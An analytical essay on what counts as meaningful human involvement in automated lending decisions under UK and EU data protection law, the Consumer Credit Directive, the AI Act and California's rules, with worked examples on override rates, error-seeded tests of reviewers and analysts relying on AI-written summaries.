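The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, interprets "meaningful human involvement" in Article 22A in its draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to the guidance's chapter on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision to someone, and while that involvement can still change the software's recommendation. The person also needs enough authority and competence to make a difference.

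In its older guidance on AI, *What is the impact of Article 22 of the UK GDPR*, the ICO called the sequence of human and AI steps "crucial" and advised that in most cases the person should come in after the automated decision and deal with the actual outcome. Together, the two texts place human involvement between the moment the software produces its result and the moment the lender acts on it. This period may last days for a yellow light, while an analyst waits for bank statements, but it lasts a fraction of a second for an online refusal, with no employee there to intervene.

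People who contribute outside the window mostly do not count. The ICO excludes anyone who only designs or builds the system, because design happens long before any real decisions about people and so "cannot directly influence or alter a specific outcome". The conclusion seems right, but the reason is weak. The manager who raised the minimum income at nine altered a specific outcome only an hour later. The reason to exclude her is that she never considered the applicant. If the final guidance relies only on timing, a lender could argue that managers who adjust their thresholds every morning are close enough to the decision to count.

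A person who only enters data does not count as a decision-maker if the software then makes the decision. This applies to an adviser who fills in the form and to an applicant who does it at home. The adviser's status is less clear when she enters a judgement. Suppose the form requires her to grade the applicant's reliability from one to five, and the software gives the grade a large weight. She has assessed this applicant, so she has done more than supply data. But if she does not know how much the grade matters, or the software can refuse the loan whatever she enters, she has little control over the result.

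Spot checks provide human involvement only in the cases that staff check. If a lender's staff examine one in 20 of 10,000 automated refusals, no person has looked at the other 9,500. The ICO therefore expects the person to meet its criteria for every decision, and expects the organisation to record what the person did. This means a lender has to show human involvement for each application, rather than once for its whole process.

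A human decision can rely heavily on automated data. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee who has often been late. If a human resources manager reviews the data and then issues a warning, the decision has meaningful human involvement. A risk analyst who studies the software's figures before refusing a yellow case is in much the same position.

None of this is settled yet. The ICO (2026) took comments on the draft until 29 May 2026 and had not issued a final version by June. The guidance's opening page, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), states that the regulator will withdraw the previous version when it finalises the new one, which will also inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Guidance is needed, as the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that organisations are unsure how the rules apply and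 that levels of human oversight vary widely. Even a final text would only be the regulator's interpretation, and a court could read Article 22A differently.

### When the software only applies a person's rule

One passage in the draft could allow the manager to count as the human decision-maker after all. The ICO says that a system which automatically applies a simple rule set by a person is not making a decision of its own. For example, if a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and its system rejects the others, a person made the decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software analyses people's letting history, landlord ratings, payment behaviour and other signals to judge whether they may rent expensive properties. That software does make a decision, because it evaluates personal information.

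Lenders will want to know which of these a minimum income requirement resembles, especially if they use the fixed rules that, by HIIG's account, predominate in German lending. A British lender with such a system could say that its management decided not to lend to anyone who earns less than £2,000 a month and that the software only carries out that decision. If that is right, the software decides nothing, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply and the lender does not need to find a person who was involved in each refusal.

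The argument works for some lending rules, such as refusing everyone under 18, which is as mechanical as refusing a type of card. It fails for a red light that combines income, spending, account transactions and a credit score, since that is plainly an evaluation of a person. It also fails for a simple cut-off on the credit score, because the score comes from profiling. A minimum income on its own falls between these cases, because it concerns the applicant's financial circumstances, unlike a payment card, but takes no judgement to apply. The ICO lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among decisions with significant effects, which suggests that it does not expect this argument to exempt lenders. A credit example in the final guidance would still be more useful to lenders than one about payment cards.

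### Why managers count for some purposes

The ICO would leave out the designers and managers whom Züger and colleagues count, but both approaches can be right for their own purposes. An auditor investigating why refusals of part-time workers doubled in June needs to find the manager who raised the minimum income, while an applicant who wants to know whether she can demand a human review only needs to know what happened to her own application.

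EU lawmakers have defined lending staff broadly where it suited their purpose. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to prove that their staff have adequate knowledge and competence. Its preamble includes front-office and back-office staff, managers and, where appropriate, board members, as long as they have an important role in the credit process (Council of the EU, 2023). This broad definition makes sense for training, because a manager who does not understand lending can harm thousands of applicants without meeting any of them.

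The same passage leaves out human resources and IT personnel whose support functions are "unrelated to the credit agreement process". Züger and colleagues would probably object to excluding the programmer who turns the bank's rules into software, but the phrase need not cover that programmer. It fits an employee who repairs laptops much better than one who codes the minimum income requirement.

### When people see only some of the cases

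A lender's process has several stages, and people may take part in only some of them or see only some of the applicants. The British researchers Reuben Binns and Michael Veale examine how this affects Article 22 in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021). The abstract for Binns's talk on this work at CIPIL, a Cambridge law centre (2020), distinguishes human intervention that varies by stage from intervention that varies by particular decision. Intervention varies by stage if software scores every applicant and a person then decides every case, and by decision if people handle some applicants and software handles the rest. In traffic-light lending, it varies both ways, because the software assesses everyone and analysts decide only the yellow cases.

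Binns and Veale identify five complications, and each has a counterpart in lending:

- **Some people may get no human input even though the process generally has enough of it.** Analysts may examine yellow cases thoroughly while the software disposes of the red ones.
- **It can be unclear where the decision is.** The bank might have refused the loan when the light turned red, when the adviser closed the file, or when the letter went out.
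- **A step may count as significant because of what it could do, or only because of what it does.** Sorting applications by colour could cost any applicant a loan, but an applicant whom the analyst approves has lost only a few days.
- **An automated step can rule out some outcomes before a person arrives.** If the software caps a loan at €5,000, an analyst who can only accept or reject that amount cannot grant the €8,000 the applicant needs.
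- **Concentrating on the last step can hide the importance of earlier ones.** A credit score may already have settled most of the matter.

They conclude that in many realistic settings, courts and regulators will struggle to find clear, fair and consistent interpretations. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, who reviewed the article for Jotwell in 2022, called the last complication perhaps the most significant. The SCHUFA judgment has since eased that complication because, as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains, the court considered the entire process of granting a loan.

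The ICO's guidance helps with two of the five. To locate the decision, the ICO advises organisations to find the step that "produces or overwhelmingly determines" the effect on the person. In a branch, this is usually the red light, not the letter. On potential effects, the ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to all their decisions unless they are confident they can tell in advance whom those decisions will significantly affect. A lender could follow this advice without first settling the legal theory.

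Government bodies, like banks, may sort people before an official sees them. *When is a decision automated?* describes a "visa streaming" tool that the UK Home Office used between 2015 and 2020 to sort visa applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. That tool was meant to support officials' decisions, whereas in traffic-light lending the colour can determine whether an official sees the case at all.

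### Whether a red-light applicant has had a human decision

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications. The software marks 600 green, 250 red and 150 yellow, and the analysts examine only the yellow ones. Unless an adviser does more than read the screen, nobody considers whether to lend to the 250 applicants marked red, even though the bank can truthfully say that a person looks at every doubtful case.

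Even if the bank's managers decided, on good evidence, that red cases do not need an analyst, they were deciding how to use the analysts' time, not whether to lend to any of the 250 applicants. The ICO's reasoning on spot checks also applies, because reviewing one file does not involve a human in the decision on another. The red-light applicants are worse off than they would be under random checks, which would give every file some chance of reaching a person.

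The bank has a stronger case for calling the adviser the human decision-maker. The German interviews suggest that advisers can take an unusual case out of the standard process. If an adviser reads an application marked red, considers whether it is unusual, and lets the refusal stand, she has arguably made the decision, provided the bank would have let her do otherwise. The same is not true of an adviser who only glances at the red light before moving on. Both refusals look the same to applicants, so the bank needs a record of what the adviser did. The bank cannot make this argument for an instant online refusal.

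Yellow cases may also be the wrong ones for analysts to concentrate on. These are the cases that the software can't clearly classify, so analysts miss those that it classifies clearly but wrongly. The man who was living on a severance payment until his pension began would have been such a case, because the software counted his income as zero. A bank that wanted analysts to catch these errors would also send them some red cases, such as applicants with no income but large savings.

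The obvious objection is the cost of having people make these decisions. In its response to draft guidelines on Article 22, AFME, a trade association for financial firms, pointed out that firms receive large numbers of applications for fairly small loans and overdrafts. It argued that automated credit checks let firms handle this volume and apply consistent criteria to everyone. This is a reasonable argument for letting software refuse the 250, but it doesn't show that a person refused them.

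The 600 green-light applicants may not have had a human decision either. Few people complain about getting a loan, but some might if the software approved less than they needed or set a high interest rate.

### How review after a refusal works

If software refused the loan, the applicant can usually have a person review the refusal under Article 22(3) of the GDPR or, in the United Kingdom, Article 22C. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls this later review "human intervention" and a person's part in the original decision "human involvement". Human involvement determines whether the rules on automated decisions apply. If they do, the lender must make human intervention available to the applicant.

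A British loan applicant's review should go roughly like this under the draft guidance:

1. When the lender gives the decision, it explains how the software reached it and how to challenge it. For a loan, this might include the data used, the period they covered and the risk factors that the software identified.
2. The applicant gives her side and supplies anything the lender missed, such as proof that she has repaid a debt.
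3. A suitably qualified person examines the data the software used together with the new evidence. This person must be able to change the decision.
4. The lender responds without undue delay and within a month at most. It may take up to two more months if the request is complex or the applicant has made several requests, but it must tell her why.

The ICO also wants organisations to analyse the results of these reviews, because reviewers who regularly change decisions may be correcting a fault in the software. Spot checks do not satisfy this safeguard either, since the applicant must be able to start the review.

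A month is too long to wait for a review when a borrower needs the money by Friday to buy a used car. But a quick review is of little use if the reviewer can't change the decision. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the GDPR, describes a hypothetical insurer whose customer's contract depends on an automated decision. It suggests that the insurer can satisfy the customer's interests by running a phone line on which she can ask a human to reconsider. The ICO's draft would allow this only if her request reaches someone who can see her data and change the result.

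Legislators outside Europe also favor this remedy. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), a survey of laws and proposals, found that those in Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit solely automated decisions by default, much like the GDPR. Those in Brazil, Québec and Uganda, among others, do not prohibit such decisions but require protections for the people affected. A right to human intervention after the decision was among the most common safeguards.

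### The wider right in the Consumer Credit Directive

EU loan applicants now have a broader right to review, which applies even when software did not act alone. Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), applies where the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". It omits the word "solely", which causes so much difficulty in Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Parliament's summary describes the right in the same way.

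This makes a large difference to applicants with a yellow light. Suppose a risk analyst considers a file containing a credit score and refuses the loan. The bank can argue that a person made the decision. If so, Article 22(3) gives the applicant nothing, but under the directive the applicant can still demand human intervention because automated processing formed part of the assessment. To get a decision reviewed, an applicant in the EU therefore no longer has to prove that nobody was close enough to it. Closeness still matters for the lender's duties under Article 22.

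The directive divides human intervention into three rights. The consumer may obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer may also express a point of view and "request a review" of both the assessment and the loan decision.

A lender that receives a request for review probably has to carry out the review. The directive says "request and obtain" for the explanation and only "request" for the review, but the paragraph opens by giving the consumer the right to "request and obtain" human intervention, and the review is part of that. Article 18(9) also requires a lender that rejects an application to tell the consumer, where applicable, about the automated processing, the right to "human assessment" and the procedure for contesting the decision.

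Article 18 gives little detail on how the review should work. It sets no deadline and does not require a different person to carry out the review, so an analyst could apparently review her own refusal unless another rule prevents it. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the obligations under the agreement. The reviewer therefore can't approve a loan just out of sympathy for an applicant's bad luck, and has to find something wrong or missing in the assessment. The reviewer may well find something, since the information must be relevant and accurate and the assessment must not rest exclusively on credit history. For example, an applicant with no current income could produce a letter confirming that a pension will start in ten months.

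Once a lender has concluded a credit agreement, it may not cancel it or change it to the consumer's detriment because it carried out the credit assessment incorrectly, unless the consumer knowingly withheld or falsified information. A lender that wants a person to catch mistaken approvals therefore has to involve that person before the parties sign. Mistaken refusals can still be reviewed afterwards.

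Because a directive is addressed to member states, applicants depend on the national laws that carry it out. Member states had to adopt these laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). Austria did so through its Verbraucherkreditgesetz 2026 (Consumer Credit Act), according to a trade association's press release, APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026). In Germany, Autohaus' *Umsetzung der neuen EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* told car dealers to prepare for the same date. Spain was late, and in early October Brussels gave it two months to adapt its rules, as Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026) reported. The legal scholar Arroyo Amayuelas calls the directive "a limited attempt at harmonisation", so the rules may differ between countries.

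### Is the reviewer a decision-maker?

There is a good case for counting someone who reviews an automated refusal as a human decision-maker. A proper reviewer considers the individual applicant and loan, and can change the decision. The ICO expects reviewers to have much the same powers and knowledge as people involved in an original decision. If the reviewer grants the loan, she has made that decision, not the software. If she studies the new evidence and still refuses, she has judged the application as fully as an analyst deciding a yellow case.

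There are two arguments for treating a later review as only a remedy. By the time a person reviews the case, the lender has already applied the refusal, and the applicant may have lost the car. The right to review under Article 22(3) also applies only where a solely automated decision has been made. If the chance of a later review made the refusal a human decision, the lender would not have to offer a review, and without one the refusal would be solely automated again. The ICO avoids this circularity in its example of a bank whose software sets credit limits in real time. A person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the outcome, and the ICO concludes that the original decision lacks meaningful human involvement.

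British law on policing similarly distinguishes between taking a decision and reconsidering it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a police force may sometimes withhold the usual safeguards, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. It must then reconsider the automated decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with "meaningful human involvement in the reconsideration". Parliament thus recognised that a person can be meaningfully involved in reconsidering a decision without having taken part in making it. The distinction also suits lending well, although these provisions don't govern it.

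When a person reviews a loan application that software has refused, the refusal and the review are best treated as two separate decisions. A genuine review gives the applicant a human decision from that point on, but the software still made the original refusal, and the lender still has the duties that came with it.

Review on request also does nothing for applicants who never ask. Suppose software refuses 1,000 people, 40 of them request a review, and 12 of those get their loans. The lender could advertise that 30% of reviews succeed, yet its reviewers have seen only 4% of the refusals and changed 1.2%. The 30% would not be a reliable estimate of the software's error rate, because people who know their file contains a mistake are more likely to request a review.

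Human review does not always favour the borrower. *Second Opinions* used data from LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selected some borrowers for verification by staff. Among borrowers with identical observable credit profiles, those verified by staff got significantly higher interest rates. The staff's adjustments also predicted later defaults better than the software's estimate alone, so the staff seem to have detected real risks. These borrowers had not been refused or asked for a review, so the result can't show how appeals turn out. But it suggests that an applicant who challenges the price of a loan offer could end up with a worse offer.

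A lender could try to make the two decisions harder to tell apart by calling its software's answer a "provisional refusal" that becomes final after seven days unless the applicant asks for a person. This might work for applicants who ask, because a person would get involved before the refusal took effect, but the software would still have decided alone for those who let the week pass. The lender would also have to show that the refusal was provisional in practice. If it had already released the money set aside for the loan, or the applicant could no longer get the advertised rate, the lender had applied the decision on the first day.

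## The ability to influence the outcome

A person can open an application at the right moment, think hard about the applicant and still be unable to change the decision. The ability to influence a decision has several parts, although Züger and colleagues treat it as a single criterion, and someone who lacks one part may get little use out of the others.

### Five ways to lose the same loan

Suppose a nurse applies for a €9,000 loan. The bank's software recommends refusal because its records still show a car loan that she repaid in the spring. A letter in her file proves the repayment. An analyst checks every refusal before it goes out, so the nurse should get her loan if the analyst spots the mistake.

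The analyst may lack the formal authority to reverse a refusal. She reads the letter and sees what went wrong, but only head office can change the decision, and head office does not accept requests from analysts.

She might instead have the authority but not understand the software. Her screen shows a red light and a score. She doesn't know that the car loan caused the red light, or that the software can't read letters, so she assumes the software has already taken the repayment into account.

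An analyst who understands the software perfectly may never see a letter in an applicant's file, because only branch staff can open the system where applicants' documents are stored. If she does have access, she may have four minutes for each file, and the letter may be on page 37.

A reviewer may be afraid to reverse an automated refusal. For example, she may find a letter that supports the application and be able to approve the loan with two clicks. But if her manager questions her about every refusal she reverses and never about one she confirms, and a colleague who reversed many refusals lost his bonus, she may confirm the refusal anyway.

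The nurse gets no loan from any of these analysts, and the bank's log records each time that an analyst reviewed the case. Having more of one part of this ability rarely makes up for lacking another. Unlimited time doesn't help an analyst who has no authority, nor does authority help if the analyst cannot see the letter.

The analyst who fears a penalty for overriding the recommendation is the hardest to classify, because she could still have changed the outcome. Some extra work is reasonable, since a bank should want her to explain an override in writing. The problem arises when she faces consequences for reversing a bad refusal but none for confirming it.

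### What the official texts require

Regulators and lawmakers have their own lists of what the person needs. Under the ICO's draft guidance, the timing of the person's involvement matters, and the person should also be able to influence the outcome and have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the "relevant data and factors on which the decision was based".

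That last phrase is too narrow if lenders read it literally. The nurse's refusal was based on a wrong record, and the letter that disproves that record was not among the data the software used. An analyst who checked only those data would miss the error. However, the ICO calls its list non-exhaustive, so the analyst could also consider the letter.

The European guidelines on automated decisions, WP 251, are better on this point. Data protection authorities adopted the current version in February 2018, and Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes the central passage on its website. WP 251 says the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider "all the relevant data". A company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", for example by having an employee routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the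 result.

The AEPD's post *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* starts with authority and gives the example of a prison officer who handles an inmate's request for parole. An algorithm predicts the risk of reoffending and a judge decides. Like an adviser who reads out a red light, the officer can change neither the prediction nor the decision.

The AEPD then asks whether the person is trained to dispute the decision and whether anything discourages them from doing so. It mentions a cap on the number of disputed decisions, harm to the person who disputes one, and an organisation's reluctance to question a system it has invested in. It also warns about deference to the system's apparent authority and suggests that some processes need more than one supervisor.

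The AEPD includes information, resources and time under "means". A person overseeing decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day would need to read 21 pages a minute, which the AEPD considers generally unfeasible. By the same calculation, a lending analyst with 60 files of 40 pages each in an eight-hour day would have eight minutes per file and would need to read five pages a minute, without pausing to think or telephone anyone.

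The EU's AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires makers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret their output, and disregard, override or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite contrary evidence, although awareness of this bias is a modest protection against it.

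Even a well-designed override button is of little use if the bank tells its staff not to press it. A separate duty on organisations that use high-risk systems addresses this problem. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Support could include enough time, though the provision does not mention it.

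Lenders do not have to comply with these duties until 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the date for this class of high-risk system. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* lists credit scoring among the systems affected. Software that only carries out rules written by people may fall outside the Act, so for a bank with a rule-based traffic light, the duties might apply to the score it buys but not to the light. Complying with Article 14 also doesn't settle whether a decision is solely automated under the GDPR, because a lender could comply and still have an analyst who never looks at the red cases.

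### California's definition of human involvement

California has the most compact definition. Its rules apply to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. Francis and Gluck (2025), in *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, set out what counts as involvement. The human reviewer must:

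- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision.

The reviewer must meet all three conditions. The analyst reviewing the nurse's case would fail the second if she never saw the letter, no matter how carefully she studied the score.

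The rules cover decisions to grant or deny a loan. They took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) from the CPPA, the state's privacy regulator. From then on, a lender that makes these decisions without human involvement must notify applicants before it uses automated technology, explain its use on request, and let them opt out unless an exception applies, such as a qualifying appeal to a human. The underlying law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, exempts data covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes much of what lenders hold on borrowers. The definition may therefore govern fewer loans than its wording suggests.

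An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. According to the CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025), the agency narrowed the definition after public comments to focus on the riskier uses without any human involvement and to simplify compliance. It may revisit the definition. The American privacy group EPIC (2025) objected that, by leaving out systems that assist a human, the new definition ignored people's tendency to over-rely on automated systems.

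EPIC's objection is strong against a lender that gives an analyst authority and training and then assumes she is involved. It is weaker against the definition itself, because the second condition requires her to analyse the case. Francis and Gluck consider the bar for human involvement relatively high, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the rules apply only when the human role is "essentially removed or rudimentary". An analyst who spends 20 minutes on the score but ignores the bank statements has more than a rudimentary role, yet she still fails the second condition.

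### Time and penalties are mostly missing

| Text | Authority | Understanding | Information | Time | Freedom from penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO draft guidance | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | Training in the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks | Data and factors behind the decision | Not listed | Not listed |
| WP 251 | Authority to change the decision | Competence to change it | All the relevant data | Not listed | Not listed |
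| AEPD post | Authority or an assigned task that allows a change | Training in the subject and the system | Applicant's data, context and whatever else the reviewer needs | Enough for each decision | No pressure, cap or harm for disputing decisions |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to override or reverse the output | Capacities and limits of the system; automation bias | Tools for interpreting the output | Perhaps part of "support" | Not listed |
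| California rules | Authority to make or change the decision | How to interpret and use the output | The output and any other relevant information | Not listed | Not listed |

The texts agree that a human decision-maker needs authority and some understanding of the system. These are also the easiest things for a lender to document, with a job description and a training certificate. Only the Spanish post explicitly addresses time and penalties, and it is a regulator's advice, which does not bind courts.

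The gap is smaller than it looks, because a requirement to do something implies enough time to do it. Nobody can "review and analyse" a 40-page file in 30 seconds, so a Californian lender that allows only 30 seconds has no human involvement in practice. Protection against penalties is harder to derive from the other requirements. An analyst who has read and understood everything, but keeps quiet because she fears losing her bonus, still meets all three Californian conditions.

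### What affects an analyst's judgement inside a bank

The pressures that official texts mostly leave out are prominent in the German interviews. Züger and colleagues list seven factors that they say directly affect how advisers and analysts decide individual cases. The interviews did not measure the strength of these factors, so they can't show whether bonuses, for example, matter more than training.

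Decision latitude, which they apply only to risk analysts, is the freedom to reassess an application instead of following the software. They found this freedom substantial, comparable to examining the financial data afresh. They add that more latitude does not by itself produce better decisions, and that banks should design it deliberately. For instance, a bank could let an analyst freely correct income and debt figures but require a second signature to disregard a recent default. That would limit her where mistakes cost the most but still let her help the nurse.

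Incentives can reduce an analyst's influence without changing her authority. Züger and colleagues give the example of a bonus or promotion, which may make her more cautious if it depends on the accuracy of her forecasts, or lead her to take more risks if it depends on how much she lends.

Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose the bank earns €900 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €6,000 on one that defaults. If *q* is the probability of default, the bank gains on average when

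(1 − *q*) × 900 > *q* × 6,000,

which holds for any *q* below about 13%. Now suppose the analyst gets €10 for each loan that the borrower repays and loses €500 of her bonus for each default. She gains on average only when *q* is below about 2%. If she follows her own interest, she will refuse every applicant with a risk between 2% and 13%, although the bank would profit from lending to them and has given her full authority to do so.

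An analyst's ability to influence the outcome depends on which way she wants to change it. Her bad approvals turn up in the bank's accounts a year or two later, but the bank may never notice her bad refusals, because a refused applicant cannot default. This incentive leaves her free to refuse applicants the system recommends approving, but makes her reluctant to approve those it recommends refusing.

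Error culture is how the bank deals with mistakes, including what it regards as a mistake. If discrimination does not count as one, an analyst who notices that the software keeps refusing applicants from one district has nowhere to report it. Error culture also includes whether staff can openly discuss weaknesses and criticise the system. According to Züger and colleagues, staff who fear serious consequences may also examine a case for longer. Fear can thus make an analyst read the file more carefully but discourage her from acting on it, so a bank that judged analysts only by time spent per case could overrate those who are afraid.

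Advisers and analysts also need to understand the scoring system accurately, including whether it follows fixed rules or has learned from data. The adviser who described the man living on severance pay was among the staff who called their rule-based software "AI". An adviser who believes the software has learned from thousands of earlier borrowers may assume that its result reflects what happened to borrowers like this man. An adviser who knows that it only compares current income with a minimum can see that the severance payment did not affect the result.

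The example also suggests that knowing how a system works matters more than classifying it correctly. This adviser called the system by the wrong name but knew exactly what it would overlook. Someone could also correctly call it rule-based without knowing which rules it applies. No interviewee described a loan that went wrong because staff misunderstood the software.

Only front-desk advisers have interpersonal contact with applicants, and it mainly gives them information about the applicant. Experience has an effect more like that of extra time. One credit risk expert said that someone with ten years in the job "knows very quickly where to look", while a junior takes longer. But routine can also lead an analyst to apply a familiar pattern to a case it does not fit.

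Finally, employees' influence on the outcome depends on how they see their own profession. Most interviewees regarded human expertise as central and superior, while others thought the software's recommendations "more objective". Two analysts with identical powers could therefore use them very differently. None of the official texts covers this, and it is hard to see how a regulator could address it.

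The seven factors do not include time, although Züger and colleagues mention workload when they review earlier research. A lender using their list to check its own process should add time.

### Being able to change the outcome and doing so

A person's ability to influence a decision is different from how often she uses it. The test is whether the outcome would have changed if she had judged the same application differently. If an adviser with no authority over red lights had thought the applicant a good risk, the bank's software would still have refused the loan. But the bank would have lent the money if an analyst with a yellow case had thought so.

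This test is too easy to pass, though. The analyst who never saw the nurse's letter passes it, because the nurse would have got the loan if the analyst had judged differently. But the analyst had seen nothing that gave her a reason to do so. A better test also asks whether the person's judgement would have changed if the facts had been different in a way that ought to matter. The analyst without the letter fails this test, because she would have refused the nurse whether or not the nurse had repaid the car loan.

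The first question mainly tests authority, while the second tests understanding, information and time. Fear of a penalty can keep an analyst from influencing the outcome on either count, since they may avoid looking for mistakes or may find them and keep quiet.

How often someone exercises influence is easier to count than whether they have it, but it is easy to make the mistake of counting only the times they override the software. Someone who properly examines 500 files and agrees with the software on all of them has exercised her judgement and taken part in 500 decisions, while someone who has full authority but never opens the files has taken part in none.

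British findings on recruitment show that people who are able to influence an outcome may seldom do so. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers it engaged with thought their hiring software merely supported decisions, because managers reviewed the scores and selected the candidates. However, the evidence indicated that the employers were in practice making solely automated decisions, since managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

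One of the ICO's case studies closely resembles traffic-light lending. A hiring manager can see each candidate's colour and full answers, and has been trained to review all the scores. The manager concentrates on green candidates, looks at some amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager has rubber-stamped the red rejections and that they are solely automated. The manager had the authority, training and information to review them properly, but did not make the effort or perhaps lacked the time. The ICO would probably reach the same conclusion about a bank whose analysts may open any red file but rarely do.

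### What a 1% override rate means

A lender accused of rubber-stamping might point to its override rate, the share of cases in which staff depart from the software's recommendation. The figure is easy to obtain and hard to interpret. It depends on three things that the lender may not know:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly changes. One known number is not enough to determine these three unknowns.

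Anna and Ben are invented reviewers at different banks. Each handles 10,000 applications and overrides the software 100 times. To keep the sums simple, neither changes a correct recommendation, so *f* is zero.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations | 125 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 100 | 100 |
| Errors left in place | 25 | 1,900 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

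Anna catches four out of five errors made by an accurate score, while Ben catches only one in 20 made by a poor one. Ben is a rubber stamp for most purposes, but a regulator who saw only their override rates could not tell them apart, because Anna has few errors to override and Ben misses most of his.

A high override rate is no easier to interpret. An analyst who overrides 30% of recommendations may be approving applicants whom bad software wrongly rejected, or she may be refusing everyone in a line of business where the bank once had a default. A rate of exactly zero over thousands of cases is more suspicious, because hardly any software is that good, but the reason could still be a lack of authority, time or interest.

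### A test with known errors

The bank can separate Anna from Ben only if it knows which recommendations are wrong. It seldom knows this in live lending, and for refused applicants it may never find out whether they would have repaid. It can, however, prepare files in which it has put the error itself:

1. The bank takes 100 old files and gives each a factual mistake that produces the wrong recommendation, such as a repaid loan shown as open or another person's default. Each file also contains a document that reveals the mistake.
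2. It mixes them with 100 sound files and puts them all into the reviewer's ordinary queue, marked so that no real applicant gets an answer based on them.
3. The reviewer works with the usual screens, time limits and rules on overrides.
4. The bank counts how many errors she corrects and how many sound recommendations she changes.

Suppose Anna corrects 80 of the 100 wrong recommendations and Ben corrects 5, and neither changes any of the correct ones. Chance could not plausibly explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval for the true correction rate is about 71% to 87% for Anna and about 2% to 11% for Ben. The correct recommendations are necessary because a reviewer who reversed every recommendation would otherwise score 100%.

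The bank can find out why Ben does so badly by changing one condition at a time. If he corrects 60 errors when he has 15 minutes per file instead of four, he was short of time. If he improves after a morning's training on how the software treats old loans, he lacked understanding. The bank should also ask him to mark every file he thinks is wrong, whether or not he changes the recommendation. If he marks 70 and changes 5, he can see the errors, and either the rules or the fear of a penalty is stopping him from correcting them.

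The test has limits. A reviewer who suspects a test will take more care than usual, and errors may be easier to catch when they appear in every second file than in one file in 80. The test also covers only factual mistakes, so it can't settle whether an applicant with irregular income deserves a loan.

A good score would not satisfy the ICO either, because it wants the person to meet its criteria in every decision. Anna's 80 corrections show that she could catch the error in the nurse's car loan decision, but the lender still needs a record that she opened the nurse's file. Ben's result is more damaging, because even a record that he opened every file would not make up for it. A lender would struggle to defend a reviewer who catches only 5% of errors, although no text in the table sets a minimum.

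### An analyst who reads only an AI-written summary

A harder case is an analyst who has full authority over yellow cases, plenty of time and no reason to fear a penalty. She understands the credit score, but she decides from a one-page summary that a language model wrote from 60 pages of forms, letters and bank statements, and does not read the application itself.

Suppose the applicant is a photographer whose income fell last year while she looked after her father. Her file includes a signed two-year contract that starts next month. The summary accurately describes her income as irregular and falling over the past 12 months but leaves out the contract, and the analyst refuses the loan.

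The analyst's judgement settled the outcome, since the bank would have lent the money if she had approved. The answer to the second question is worse. She would have refused the photographer with or without the contract, because the page in front of her didn't mention it. She can spot a strange claim in a summary, and sometimes a contradiction, but she can't tell from the summary alone that a fact has been left out.

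Anna can correct only the errors she can detect from the summary. Suppose she takes the 100-file test again with the same authority but sees only summaries, and the model has kept the decisive fact in 70 of them. If she still catches 80% of the errors she can see, she corrects 56. Even with perfect attention, she could correct no more than 70.

The bank can reasonably reply that people with authority have always worked from summaries, and that a manager who signs a loan based on a colleague's memo has still decided it. A good model may also find the contract on page 52 that a tired analyst would have missed. If the model's summaries include the decisive fact in 98 files, Anna corrects about 78, nearly as many as when she read everything. For an analyst with only a few minutes per case, the summary could be an improvement.

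This reply shows that summaries can be good enough to decide from, but a bank still has to check whether its own are. It also matters whether the analyst can look beyond the summary. Just as a manager can ask a colleague what he left out, an analyst can open the original documents or question the model, provided the bank lets her and she knows when to do it. To know that, she has to understand the limits of both the language model and the credit score.

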